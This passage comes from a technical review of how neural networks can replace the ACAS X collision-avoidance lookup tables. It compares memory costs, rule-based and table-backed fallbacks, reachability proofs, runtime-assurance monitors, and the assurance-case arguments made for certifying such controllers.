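| Hybrid, 99.65% agreement, 21 bytes per exception | 36 MB |
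| Hybrid, 99.65% agreement, 4 bytes per exception | 9 MB |
| Binary decision diagrams | 11.9 MB |

Dropping the scores shrinks the tables by a factor of ten. Boniol and colleagues also drop them and get about 94 MB for each of the five tables. Even stored as a simple array, the tables would fit into a computer with 512 MB of memory, but they would leave almost no room for anything else. A hybrid controller with efficiently stored exceptions needs less memory and could meet the 120 MB target that Julian and colleagues set for older avionics.

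The 9 MB row is optimistic because networks of 53 KB are unlikely to reach 99.65%. They would have one parameter for every 675 points, far fewer per point than the HCAS networks. There is room for larger networks. Giving each of the 50 parts a 1 MB network would add 50 MB, which would save memory overall if it avoided more than 12.5 million exceptions at four bytes each.

The decision diagrams are the strongest competitor. They are exact at every grid point and ran faster than the networks on every embedded board. Boniol and colleagues had to generate about 1.5 million lines of C code for them, and checked its output against every table entry. On a programmable chip, the diagram took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds per query, with little variation, but it filled more than 70% of the on-chip memory. Like the diagrams, DLR's controllers return only advisories, so they have no functional advantage.

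The case for the hybrid is stronger for much larger grids, such as those Christensen and colleagues estimate for the full standards. For the vertical system, ACAS Xa, nine networks would cover 1.2 billion points. A plain array would take 1.2 GB, or 0.6 GB with packed bits, and neither would fit into 512 MB. If the networks were still wrong at 2.23% of points, the exceptions would take about 440 MB at 17 bytes each, or 104 MB as grid indices.

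For ACAS Xu, 40 networks, as in HCAS, would cover 48 billion points, and the array would take 48 GB. At the HCAS error rate of 0.35%, there would be 168 million exceptions, which would need 3.5 GB at 21 bytes each or 0.8 GB as grid indices, which take five bytes on a grid of this size. The hybrid would be far smaller than the array but still too large for 512 MB. It would fit only if the networks were small and were wrong at no more than about 0.2% of points.

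Once the networks' size is negligible, a finer grid doesn't by itself make the hybrid more efficient, because both sizes grow in proportion to the number of points and their ratio stays at *e* × *b*/*d*. Only more accurate networks or shorter entries would lower that ratio. Decision diagrams, by contrast, can merge neighbouring points that share an advisory, and a finer grid has more of those. Nobody has built diagrams for a table of this size, so it is unclear which method would need less memory.

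Christensen and colleagues present their sizes to demonstrate the method, not as estimates for a certified ACAS X. They deliberately keep the files readable for an auditor rather than making them as small as possible.

Networks have a clearer advantage in encounters with several intruders, where the system needs the scores. At 16 bits each, the scores take up 4.5 GB in the table. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding even the lowest score would require about 15 more bits in their diagrams and make them much larger. Forty-five networks trained on the scores need under 3 MB, but an exception table built by comparing advisories doesn't correct their scores. A controller for several intruders would need a safety net that stores every point where the networks' scores are too far off, and no published design has one.

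## Fallbacks made of rules instead of table entries

A controller can use a rule to check whether the network's advisory is acceptable and override it if not, instead of storing the right advisory for every state where the network fails. Such a rule takes up hardly any memory. It also changes what the controller guarantees, because most rules aim to prevent collisions under an assumed model of aircraft motion, whether or not the resulting advisory matches the table.

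### Every encounter a network can lead to

Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove that their VCAS and HCAS networks avoid near mid-air collisions, and looked for remedies where the proof failed. For VCAS, they assumed that the intruder flies level. Each network then has three inputs: the difference in altitude, the ownship's vertical speed and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart in altitude once that time reaches zero.

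The method has five steps:

1. Cut the inputs into 653,600 cells, with the smallest ones where the aircraft are at similar altitudes.
2. Use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that each network can give in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 processor-hours.
3. Start with all cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.
4. For each cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate where the aircraft could be a second later, and collect all cells that overlap this region.
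5. Repeat step 4 until the collection includes a near collision or stops changing.

For example, a cell might cover states in which the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 10 ft/s. If the network can advise a descent there and the ownship accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², then one second later the intruder is 96 to 116 ft above the ownship, which is descending at 2.2 to 12.2 ft/s.

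The method overestimates what can happen because it treats any advisory the network gives somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in that cell. It is therefore sound but not complete, so a near collision it finds may not be real. Clavière and colleagues also analyse the closed loop formed by the aircraft and the published horizontal networks.

In the basic model, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart in altitude when the time ran out. Julian and Kochenderfer continued the calculation past that point because two aircraft flying the same way may stay close for a long time. The set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the guarantee holds at all later times.

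### Looser assumptions about the aircraft

The VCAS table comes from a probabilistic model in which a pilot told to climb accelerates at 8.3 to 16.2 ft/s². The proof fails if any path, however unlikely, leads to a collision, so Julian and Kochenderfer began with narrower acceleration limits. They allowed up to 3 ft/s² in either direction for clear of conflict and a single value for each of the other advisories, such as 12.2 ft/s² for a climb. They then widened these limits by a tolerance on either side.

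| Tolerance (ft/s²) | Smallest altitude difference when the time runs out | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

With a tolerance of 5, a pilot told to climb may accelerate at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², which is slightly more freedom than the table's model allows. However, the margin is then only one foot. The proof also allows less acceleration than the table's model during clear of conflict, when the ownship may accelerate by up to 8 ft/s² in either direction instead of 10.7.

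The HCAS proof is more fragile. The separation of 1,046 ft reported earlier holds only if both aircraft keep exactly to their assumed turn rates, which means the intruder never turns. It also assumes that a strong turn changes the heading by 3.5 degrees a second, while the table's model averages 3 degrees. Allowing even a slight tolerance in the turn rates made a near collision reachable.

### Online costs and a lower price for alerts

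Julian and Kochenderfer also modelled a pilot who takes up to three seconds to follow an advisory. With this delay, many near collisions became reachable in VCAS because the network kept reversing its advice. For example, the network may advise a descent when the intruder is just above the ownship, while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, and the network now advises a climb. By then the pilot may have begun the descent, back towards the intruder.

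They solved this with an online cost, a penalty that the system adds to an advisory's score in flight, which they modelled as a strict rule. The controller counts reversals, and when the network would reverse a second time, it repeats the previous advisory. With this rule, no near collision was reachable despite the three-second delay. The rule needs only a counter and the last few advisories. However, the proof covers only VCAS with level intruders and no tolerance in the accelerations.

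The strict version also works with networks that have learned only the winning advisory, such as DLR's, because it never needs a second choice. A graded penalty would need reliable scores for all the advisories, which these networks don't provide.

For HCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer changed the table instead. They lowered the penalty for alerting, recalculated the scores and trained new networks, which turn away from intruders in a larger region. The new networks avoided near collisions even when every turn rate could be off by 0.2 degrees a second. The networks also alert more often, although Julian and Kochenderfer don't report by how much. A project that takes the standard's table as its requirement can't use this remedy, because it replaces the table.

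The problem of sensor errors remains unsolved for HCAS. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the range, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the networks could give both strong left and strong right, so in the model the advisories could alternate until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the rule against second reversals for this case too, but did not test it.

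### Constraints built into the network

A designer can also build the rule into the network, so that it cannot give certain advisories. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) does this for a property called safeability. An advisory violates safeability if it leads to a state from which no later advisory can prevent a near collision. Earlier tests had found thousands of such violations in VCAS networks.

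Their network has two sets of outputs, *G*₀ and *G*₁. Training can shape *G*₀ freely, while the structure of *G*₁ ensures that the forbidden advisory never scores best. The final scores are

*F*(*x*) = *ς*(*x*) × *G*₀(*x*) + (1 − *ς*(*x*)) × *G*₁(*x*),

where *ς*(*x*) is 0 in the region where the advisory is forbidden and rises smoothly towards 1 with distance from it. Inside the region only *G*₁ counts, so the rule holds however the training goes. It holds at every point, not just on a grid. Each extra constraint can double the number of output sets, but constraints whose regions don't overlap need far fewer.

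Mell and colleagues tested this on two parts of the VCAS table:

| | Previous advisory: clear of conflict | Previous advisory: climb at 1,500 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network: agreement with the table | 96.87% | 93.89% |
| Ordinary network: violations | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| Constrained network: agreement with the table | 96.69% | 94.78% |
| Constrained network: violations | 0% | 0% |

The constraint barely reduced accuracy, but the constrained networks still differ from the table at 3 to 5% of points, and the rule only ensures that these errors don't make a near collision unavoidable. Christensen and colleagues write that, of the approaches used for HCAS and VCAS, only table-backed safety nets have built-in protection against wrong outputs. The constrained network also has such protection, but against a narrower class of errors.

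*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies a similar idea by adding a correction step to the 45 published ACAS Xu networks. With this step, all 45 satisfy the Reluplex properties that apply to them, up from nine. Property 2, which Katz and colleagues judged too strict, probably accounts for nearly all of the 36 failures, so the correction mostly changes behaviour that is not a fault.

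### Envelopes proved in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A proof in this logic can show that a property holds after any number of control cycles. Jeannin and colleagues used it to prove a control envelope for collision avoidance. The envelope specifies which advisories are safe in each state but leaves the choice among them open.

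*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this envelope to check networks. A tool turns the envelope into a formula that is true when an advisory is allowed. A verifier then searches for a state in which the network's advisory makes the formula false. If no such state exists, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for unlimited time.

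The formula contains squared terms, because distance grows with the square of time under constant acceleration, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines, run an ordinary verifier on the linear problem and check any remaining candidate counterexamples exactly. They also divide the inputs into regions so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same one repeatedly. This reduced the number of queries from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

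They analysed VCAS networks with six layers of 45 neurons, for level intruders and 6 to 40 seconds to the loss of horizontal separation:

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
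| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

The eight analyses took about 28 hours in total. "Safe" means that no advisory other than clear of conflict leads to a collision, since the analysis excludes clear of conflict. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two safe networks failed as well.

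These results look much worse than those of Julian and Kochenderfer, but the two studies used different networks and covered different states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from their beginning, so they considered only states that their networks can lead to. Teuber and colleagues started from every state in which the envelope can still prevent a collision, so some of their counterexamples may never occur in flight. Others may come from flaws in the table, since Jeannin and colleagues had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

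Teuber and colleagues suggest using the counterexample regions to retrain a network or to build a fallback controller. They retrained a cruise control network that was unsafe for about 3% of inputs. After two rounds of training in the unsafe regions, it was safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over. They did not build a fallback for VCAS. A collision avoidance system has no equivalent of an emergency brake, because flying straight on may be the worst choice.

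A fallback could store all 114,000 regions and take over whenever the state lies in one of them. Each region is a three-dimensional solid, and with ten sides on average the list would take about 18 MB. This is more than the 14 MB that DLR's VCAS exceptions need at 17 bytes each, and the list covers only level intruders. Evaluating the formula in flight instead of storing the regions would take far less memory. The queries contain at most 112 elementary conditions, so checking a single state would take very little computation. If the network's advisory fails this check, the controller could issue the best-scored advisory that passes.

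### One encounter with a table extract and with rules

Teuber and colleagues show an encounter in which the previous advisory was to climb, the network reverses to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The same situation with made-up numbers shows how the fallbacks differ. The ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), a level intruder is 50 ft below, and the aircraft lose horizontal separation in six seconds. The network advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min. If the ownship responds immediately and accelerates at 13.4 ft/s², its position after six seconds depends on how long it follows this advice:

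| Ownship's manoeuvre | Position after 6 s |
|---|---|
| Keeps climbing | 200 ft above the intruder |
| Descends throughout | 7 ft below |
| Descends for 2 s, then climbs | 146 ft above |
| Descends for 3 s, then climbs | 79 ft above |

Suppose the network advises the ownship to descend, but the table advises it to keep climbing. The grid-point sweep finds the mismatch, so the controller never issues the descent and the aircraft pass 200 ft apart. If the table also advises the descent, the sweep finds no mismatch and the controller steers the ownship into the intruder.

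A simple rule could calculate the final separation for each advisory and reject any that would leave the aircraft within 100 ft of each other. It would reject the descent regardless of the table entry. The controller would then issue the remaining advisory with the best score, which might be a stronger climb than the one in the table.

The safeability rule intervenes later. After one or two seconds of descent, a climb can still keep the aircraft more than 100 ft apart, so the rule allows the descent twice and blocks it only in the third second. This prevents the near collision, but the ownship reverses twice and passes 54 ft closer than it would with the table's advice.

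The rule against second reversals would make matters worse, because it would allow the change from climb to descent as the first reversal and then block the return to a climb. The proof by Julian and Kochenderfer shows that this doesn't happen with their networks, but it doesn't cover others. Adding both rules to a controller without analysing how they interact could therefore cause the collision that each is meant to prevent.

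### The Simplex pattern

The Simplex architecture is a standard way in other fields to combine an untrusted controller with a trusted one. A monitor watches the system while a high-performance controller runs it. If the situation becomes dangerous, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that can bring the system back to safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for aircraft is a working example of this kind of protection, called run-time assurance, although it contains no neural network.

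In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) measured the pattern on two machines controlled by neural networks. One balances a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its monitor calculates an index from the angles and speeds. A conventional controller can recover the pendulum as long as the index is below 1, and it takes over when the index reaches 1. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, because without this gap the two controllers could alternate rapidly. Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds, while the whole cycle, including the network, took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4 available.

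The pendulum's monitor checks only the present state, so a bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. In the encounter above, however, the ownship can still recover after two seconds of descent, so a monitor that checks only the present state would allow a third second, after which it could no longer recover.

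Nesti and colleagues' other machine is a rover with a laser scanner. Near obstacles, the monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue. The rover stopped for a cardboard box thrown in its path, and the monitor limited its speed when a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide.

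In 2020, members of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium that includes Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, recommended this approach for learned components in aircraft. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, the project's final report, conclude that such monitors can keep a system adequately safe if they detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. Their main conditions are:

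- Trusted components control the switch.
- The monitor and the backup are independent of the learned component to a degree that suits the function's criticality. This may include separate sensors, power and computers.
- The monitor meets a development standard that matches the consequences of a failure.
- Any reduced function of the backup is sufficient in every foreseeable situation.

A hybrid ACAS Xu controller with a table extract has a similar structure, but its check module tests only the aircraft's state, not the network's output. It therefore won't detect a memory fault that changes the network's weights in flight, whereas a rule that tests the output would catch the errors that lead to a collision. The safety net contains advisories only for states where the network is known to fail, so there is no backup advisory if the network misses its deadline in any other state. Nesti's pendulum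 monitor also switches when the network's output arrives late, because its conventional controller can take over from any recoverable state.

The AVSI report also warns that several monitors may react at the same time and interfere with one another, as the two rules in the example would.

### Agreement with the table or freedom from collisions

The fallbacks differ in how far they have been tried on ACAS networks, and only the table extract ensures agreement with the table:

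| | Memory | What it guarantees | Tested on ACAS networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table extract | About 14 MB for VCAS at 17 bytes per exception | The table's advisory at every grid point | Yes, on HCAS and VCAS |
| Rule against second reversals | A counter and a few past advisories | No near collision with level intruders and the narrowest acceleration limits | Yes, in a reachability proof for VCAS |
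| Constraint built into the network | Extra output layers | No advisory that makes a near collision unavoidable | Yes, on two parts of VCAS |
| Envelope formula in flight | At most about a hundred conditions | No near collision under the envelope's motion model | No, only the networks were checked against it |

A rule's guarantee depends on its motion model. If the pilot responds more slowly or the intruder manoeuvres harder than the model allows, the rule may accept an advisory that leads to a collision. The table extract's guarantee holds whatever the aircraft do, but the extract prevents collisions only as well as the full table does.

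Rules can also cause unneeded alerts, while a table extract alerts exactly as often as the table does, at least when the controller rounds its inputs. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), which analyses a monitor for a neural network flying a wingman aircraft, requires the monitor to act only when necessary and calls for designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. None of the studies of rules on ACAS networks reports these rates. A cautious rule that rejects a clear-of-conflict advisory too early would bring back the nuisance alerts that ACAS X was designed to reduce.

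Switching between the network and DLR's table extract has no visible effect, because both give the table's advisory. With a rule, the network may continue to choose the rejected advisory. In the example encounter, the simple rule rejects the descent for three cycles. After three seconds of climbing, it accepts the descent, because the ownship would still be 140 ft above the intruder at the end of the six seconds. If both aircraft are flying the same way, the ownship would then continue down towards the intruder. A gap between the two switching thresholds, as on the pendulum, would keep the ownship climbing for longer. The designer must also feed the advisory actually issued, not the one the network chose, back into the controller as the previous advisory. Otherwise the next cycle would select a network trained for a manoeuvre the aircraft is not flying.

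## The certification argument built by Airbus, ONERA and their partners

Before an aircraft system can enter service, its manufacturer must convince the authorities that it complies with the regulations. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes certification as the evaluation of an argument. Manufacturers usually make most of that argument by following mature standards such as DO-178C, but she points out that these standards don't address machine learning, particularly the training phase. Damour and colleagues therefore wrote their own argument for the 2021 hybrid controller, in the form of an assurance case.

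### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system and works down to the evidence for it. The assurance-case notation in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* comes from RESSAC, a European industry project that contributed to Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative for an alternative route to certification. Like most notations of this kind, it goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. The table below applies it to one box where the advisory is strong left at all eight corners.

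| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the applicant wants to establish | In this box, the controller always issues strong left |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim applies | One intruder at a known position, speeds of 438 and 414 ft/s, no vertical separation |
| Evidence | Documents that support the claim | The table's entries at the corners, the verifier's proof for the box, test results for the check module |
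| Reasoning | Why the evidence establishes the claim | The check module passes the state to the network, which can give no other advisory there |
| Backing | Why the reasoning is reliable | The published proof that DeepPoly never confirms a false property |
| Defeater | A circumstance in which the claim may be false | The flight computer rounds its results, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic |

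Evidence and backing play different roles. Rerunning the verifier on this box and getting the same answer would add evidence. An error in the mathematics behind DeepPoly would undermine the backing, and therefore the argument for every box DeepPoly had proved.

The engineers can answer this defeater with the stricter proof described earlier, which leaves a margin for rounding. They can also narrow the claim or assign the box to the safety net. Otherwise, a reviewer should treat the claim as unproven.

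### What the 2021 case covers

The complete case has 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. It is meant to show that the learned part of the controller meets the system and safety requirements completely and correctly, and that the team worked with enough discipline to make development errors unlikely.

ARP4754A distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. A network that perfectly copies a faulty table would pass verification but should fail validation.

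To save space, Damour and colleagues published only three parts of the case, covering requirement capture, robustness and subsystem validation. Outside reviewers can therefore judge the main line of the argument but not most of its 120 elements.

### Requirement capture

Here the team claims to have properly defined what the controller must do. This claim depends on two narrower ones, one about functional requirements and one about performance requirements.

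Damour and colleagues argue that, for the functional requirements, the table's decisions are the reference for the whole controller. The networks and the safety net therefore need equivalent properties, and the switch between them must work properly. For the networks, this is the agreement property. The main evidence is the standard, which already contains the table, so this step needs little new work.

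A reviewer could object to the word "equivalent", because in boxes with several advisories the networks meet a looser requirement than the safety net.

The team could remove this difference by sending every such mixed box to the safety net. In the 2021 slice, this would add as many as 39,500 boxes to the 6,912 that failed with regular50, and storing the corners of all these boxes would take about 1.1 MB instead of 166 kB. If 13% of the boxes were mixed at other speeds too, the safety net would have to cover about 4.8 million mixed boxes for each time value, which would use up much of the memory that the networks save.

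The published part of the argument doesn't break down the performance requirements, which matter because a correct advisory is useless if it arrives late. A reviewer would want to see a limit on running time, the number of intruders the controller must handle within that limit, and what happens when it misses the deadline.

### Robustness of the networks

Robustness usually means that small changes in the input don't cause wrong outputs. Damour and colleagues build on an existing argument pattern, which requires a team to identify and mitigate the real-world situations to which the system is not robust. They count any box without a proof of the agreement property as such a situation. The verifiers identify these boxes, and the controller mitigates them by switching to the safety net.

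The boxes cover the whole slice without gaps, and each one either has a proof or is handled by the safety net. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the networks fail. An error could get through only if the verifier wrongly reported a proof.

A mathematical theorem backs DeepPoly, but the backing for Reluplex is weaker because its floating-point arithmetic can introduce errors. Engineers could test both by running the networks at the corners of the proved boxes and at random points inside them. A single forbidden advisory would show that a proof is wrong. Passing the test would not prove the verifiers correct, but the test takes little computation and doesn't use their code.

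The safety net and the check module are ordinary software, so existing standards cover them. The evidence could be tests showing that the extract matches the table and that the check module recognises every failed box. The extract and the list of failed boxes are both finite, so engineers can test every entry.

The weak point is the phrase "real-world situations". The 2021 proofs assume one pair of speeds and exact knowledge of the intruder's position. A reviewer could accept the claim if its context stated these limits, but a controller approved only for those two speeds would have no practical use.

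### Simulated encounters

Damour and colleagues do not think that verifying the networks against the table also validates them, even though the authorities have recognised the table as part of a standard. Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back to individual requirements as they do with ordinary code, so further assurance may be needed that the networks' properties are correct and complete. Damour and colleagues developed tests that simulate encounters with both the hybrid controller and the real table and compare how the two behave. Their conclusion lists simulation and reachability analysis among the evidence still to be added.

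Simulation can find faults that the box proofs cannot. For example, if the check module received the bearing in degrees while the list of failed boxes was in radians, every proof would still be correct. However, the module would look up the wrong boxes and send unsafe states to the networks. A few simulated encounters would probably reveal this.

It is much less effective at finding rare faults. Katz and colleagues write that the 1.5 million encounters simulated in earlier certification work cannot prove that a network has no faulty behaviour. Bak and Tran measured how much such a campaign would miss, using the published networks, which they already knew to be unsafe. They ran 1.5 million random encounters a hundred times, once with both aircraft at the same altitude and once with the vertical separation shrinking:

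| | Same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated near collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a near collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

If 0.07 near collisions are expected in a campaign of 1.5 million encounters, the campaign has about a 93% chance of finding none. Working backwards from the collision found near collisions with a fast ownship that even 150 million simulations missed.

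Comparing two controllers second by second is more sensitive than counting collisions, because it also detects wrong advisories that happen to do no harm. The number of simulations needed is manageable. Clavière and colleagues give a typical aircraft requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose a drone has one encounter every 100 flight hours and every dangerous difference from the table is catastrophic. Dangerous differences must then occur in fewer than one in 10 million encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million simulated encounters without a dangerous difference, and Julian and colleagues have already simulated 10 million.

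The harder task is to simulate a realistic mix of encounters. The calculation is valid only if each type of encounter is as frequent in the simulation as in real traffic, and drones may fly in ways that existing traffic data don't reflect. The team also has to decide in advance which departures from the table count as dangerous, since the agreement property allows the hybrid controller to depart from it in mixed boxes. One option is to limit how much closer the aircraft may pass than they would with the table.

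### The defeater about standardised data

Damour and colleagues include a defeater in the validation part that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. This could be true in two ways.

The network may have learned something other than the table. The box proofs and the simulated comparison both address this risk, and together they do so reasonably well for the speeds and times they cover.

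The table itself may also be unsafe in some encounters, and comparing the network with it can't reveal this. The team answers that the authorities have already recognised the table. That is a good argument when the replacement only saves memory, because an airframer with enough memory could install the table without proving again that it is safe.

However, the authorities recognised the table as part of a complete system that also tracks other aircraft and weights several state estimates. The argument applies in full only if the rest of the system stays the same and the hybrid controller behaves like the table within it. A controller that agrees with the table on the best advisory may still behave differently when the system adds up scores.

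### What closed-loop analysis can add

The agreement property concerns a single decision, while closed-loop analysis follows the whole series of decisions and aircraft responses that can lead to a collision.

Clavière, Pagetti and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as an alternative to setting requirements for the network. They argued that a network's specification is usually just a set of examples, which doesn't define correct behavior for the inputs between them. The agreement property of 2021 avoids this problem for ACAS Xu by turning the table's points into a requirement for whole boxes of inputs, but it does not establish that the resulting system is safe.

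They examined encounters at equal altitude in which the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and detects an intruder at a distance of 8,000 ft. The intruder flies straight at 600 ft/s. They divided the possible starting positions and headings of the intruder into 198,764 cells and followed each one for up to 20 seconds:

1. Enclose every position that the aircraft could reach during the next second.
2. Use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give at the start of that second.
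3. Continue separately with each of these advisories, merging similar cases when there are more than five.
4. Stop when the intruder has left the 8,000 ft circle in every case, which proves the starting cell safe.
5. If a near collision remains possible, split the cell into eight and try again, at most twice.

In step 1 they enclose the whole movement during each second, not just the position at the end of it. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 1,300 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft wide collision zone in less than 0.8 seconds, so a check once a second could miss the crossing. Bak and Tran check only at whole seconds, which weakens their proof that a rounded version of the system is safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The near collisions they found are still real.

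The analysis took about 12 days on 24 processor cores and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. For intruders approaching from the front left or front right, the figure was only about 75%.

Some of the other 9.7% of cells are probably safe, but the method couldn't prove it because it overestimates the possible positions. In others, no controller could have kept the aircraft apart. In an exact head-on encounter, for example, the ownship flies straight for the first second because each advisory takes effect a second after the measurement. Even if it then makes a strong turn until the aircraft pass, they come within about 485 ft of each other, just under the 500 ft limit. The table would fail in this encounter too, so finding out how much risk the networks add would require running the same analysis on the table.

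Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller in starting states without a proof. If the fallback were a table extract, it would take a lot of memory, because it would need the entries for the starting state and for every state that the encounter could pass through afterwards.

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. In one, both fly at 600 ft/s towards each other from 120,000 ft apart, so they would collide after 100 seconds. They represent the possible states as star sets, each defined by a centre point, direction vectors and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. Applying a network's weighted sums to a star set gives exactly another star set, which keeps the estimates tight.

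The networks avoided the intruder in all ten encounters, but the starting sets contained only a small uncertainty in the ownship's position. In one tail chase, the tool ran out of memory until the researchers limited that uncertainty to one direction. They also had the networks decide every two seconds instead of every second. Christensen and colleagues cite star-set work as showing that the networks preserve the table's advisory structure. But the ten encounters test whether the aircraft stay apart, and a network could pass them while often disagreeing with the table.

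All these results concern networks without a safety net, and Clavière and colleagues used different speeds from those in the 2021 proofs. The results therefore can't simply be added to the assurance case as evidence for the hybrid controller.

Bak and Tran's method could provide such evidence, because it only has to run the controller on a finite number of rounded states. It works on networks of any size and, as they point out, might work for other kinds of machine learning, so one could also use it on the complete hybrid controller or the original table. For the networks, it started from 1,267,200 groups of near-collision states. Running it on the table would show whether the encounters it found with the networks also end in near collisions there, which would help to answer the defeater about standardised data.

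Engineers could also use the agreement property to verify every hybrid controller at once. They would analyse the table alone, assuming that the controller may issue any advisory found at a corner of the current box. If no collision were reachable under this assumption, every controller with the agreement property would be safe, whatever its weights. After retraining, the team would only need to prove the agreement property again. The analysis might well fail, however, because the boxes are large. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 74 million small cells for the simpler HCAS, and their proof allowed almost no variation in the turns.

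Closed-loop analysis can't replace the agreement property either. A controller that turned away from every distant aircraft might avoid all collisions and still be useless because it alerted constantly. The table balances collisions against alerts, and the network preserves that balance to the extent that it agrees with the table.

### The 2022 argument patterns

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022) presents the argument as a set of patterns, which are arguments with blanks to fill in, and applies them to ACAS Xu. The robustness part of the 2021 case could become this pattern: "Using [method], the team has identified every situation in which [component] violates [property], and [fallback] handles these situations." For ACAS Xu, the blanks would be filled with the verifiers, the networks, the agreement property and the table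 extract.

For some systems, a team can't complete every part of the pattern. For example, no table lists the right answer for every camera image given to a network that recognises runways, so the team can't identify every violation. A reviewer could still use the pattern to see what is missing. Work on such systems has continued within the initiative to which RESSAC contributed. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies Overarching Properties to a learned system at the most demanding development assurance level.

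The patterns follow the standard that two working groups, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, were drafting for machine learning in aviation. According to Christensen and colleagues, the patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a common graphical format for assurance cases, and link the evidence from training and verification to the draft's learning assurance objectives. The core argument is that the table is a formal specification, so showing that the network matches it exactly amounts to checking every requirement exhaustively, and that the safety net corrects the remaining disagreements.

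This is more convincing for DLR's rounded inputs than for the 2021 boxes, where agreement is not always exact. Gabreau and colleagues also released no networks or code, so a reviewer can follow the argument but not repeat the work.

They warn that their patterns are a free interpretation of a draft and may need to change to fit the final standard. Some of them belong to the working group, and Pagetti (2023), in *Towards AI-based applications certification*, lists active participation in it among her research chair's main accomplishments. They are well placed to know what the draft's objectives mean, but their involvement also means that their conclusion that the design can satisfy these objectives is not an independent assessment.

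Neither version of the argument includes a measure of how confident a reviewer should be in each step. If a conclusion depended on 40 independent steps and each were 99% certain, the probability that all of them were correct would be only 67%. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for asking experts how uncertain they are about each part of a case and calculating the effect on the conclusion, and tries it on an argument about the robustness of machine learning models. For the hybrid controller, experts would probably be least certain of the assumption about the speeds.

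## What aviation authorities ask for and how far the evidence answers it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide which evidence counts when an applicant argues for a system. Both acknowledge that DO-178C and its companion standards are not enough for a trained network, and neither has finished the rules that will supplement them.

### Why the software rules fit a trained network badly

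DO-178C assumes that engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements and write code for each one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* where a trained network departs from this process. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they describe the problem as future applicants for certification.

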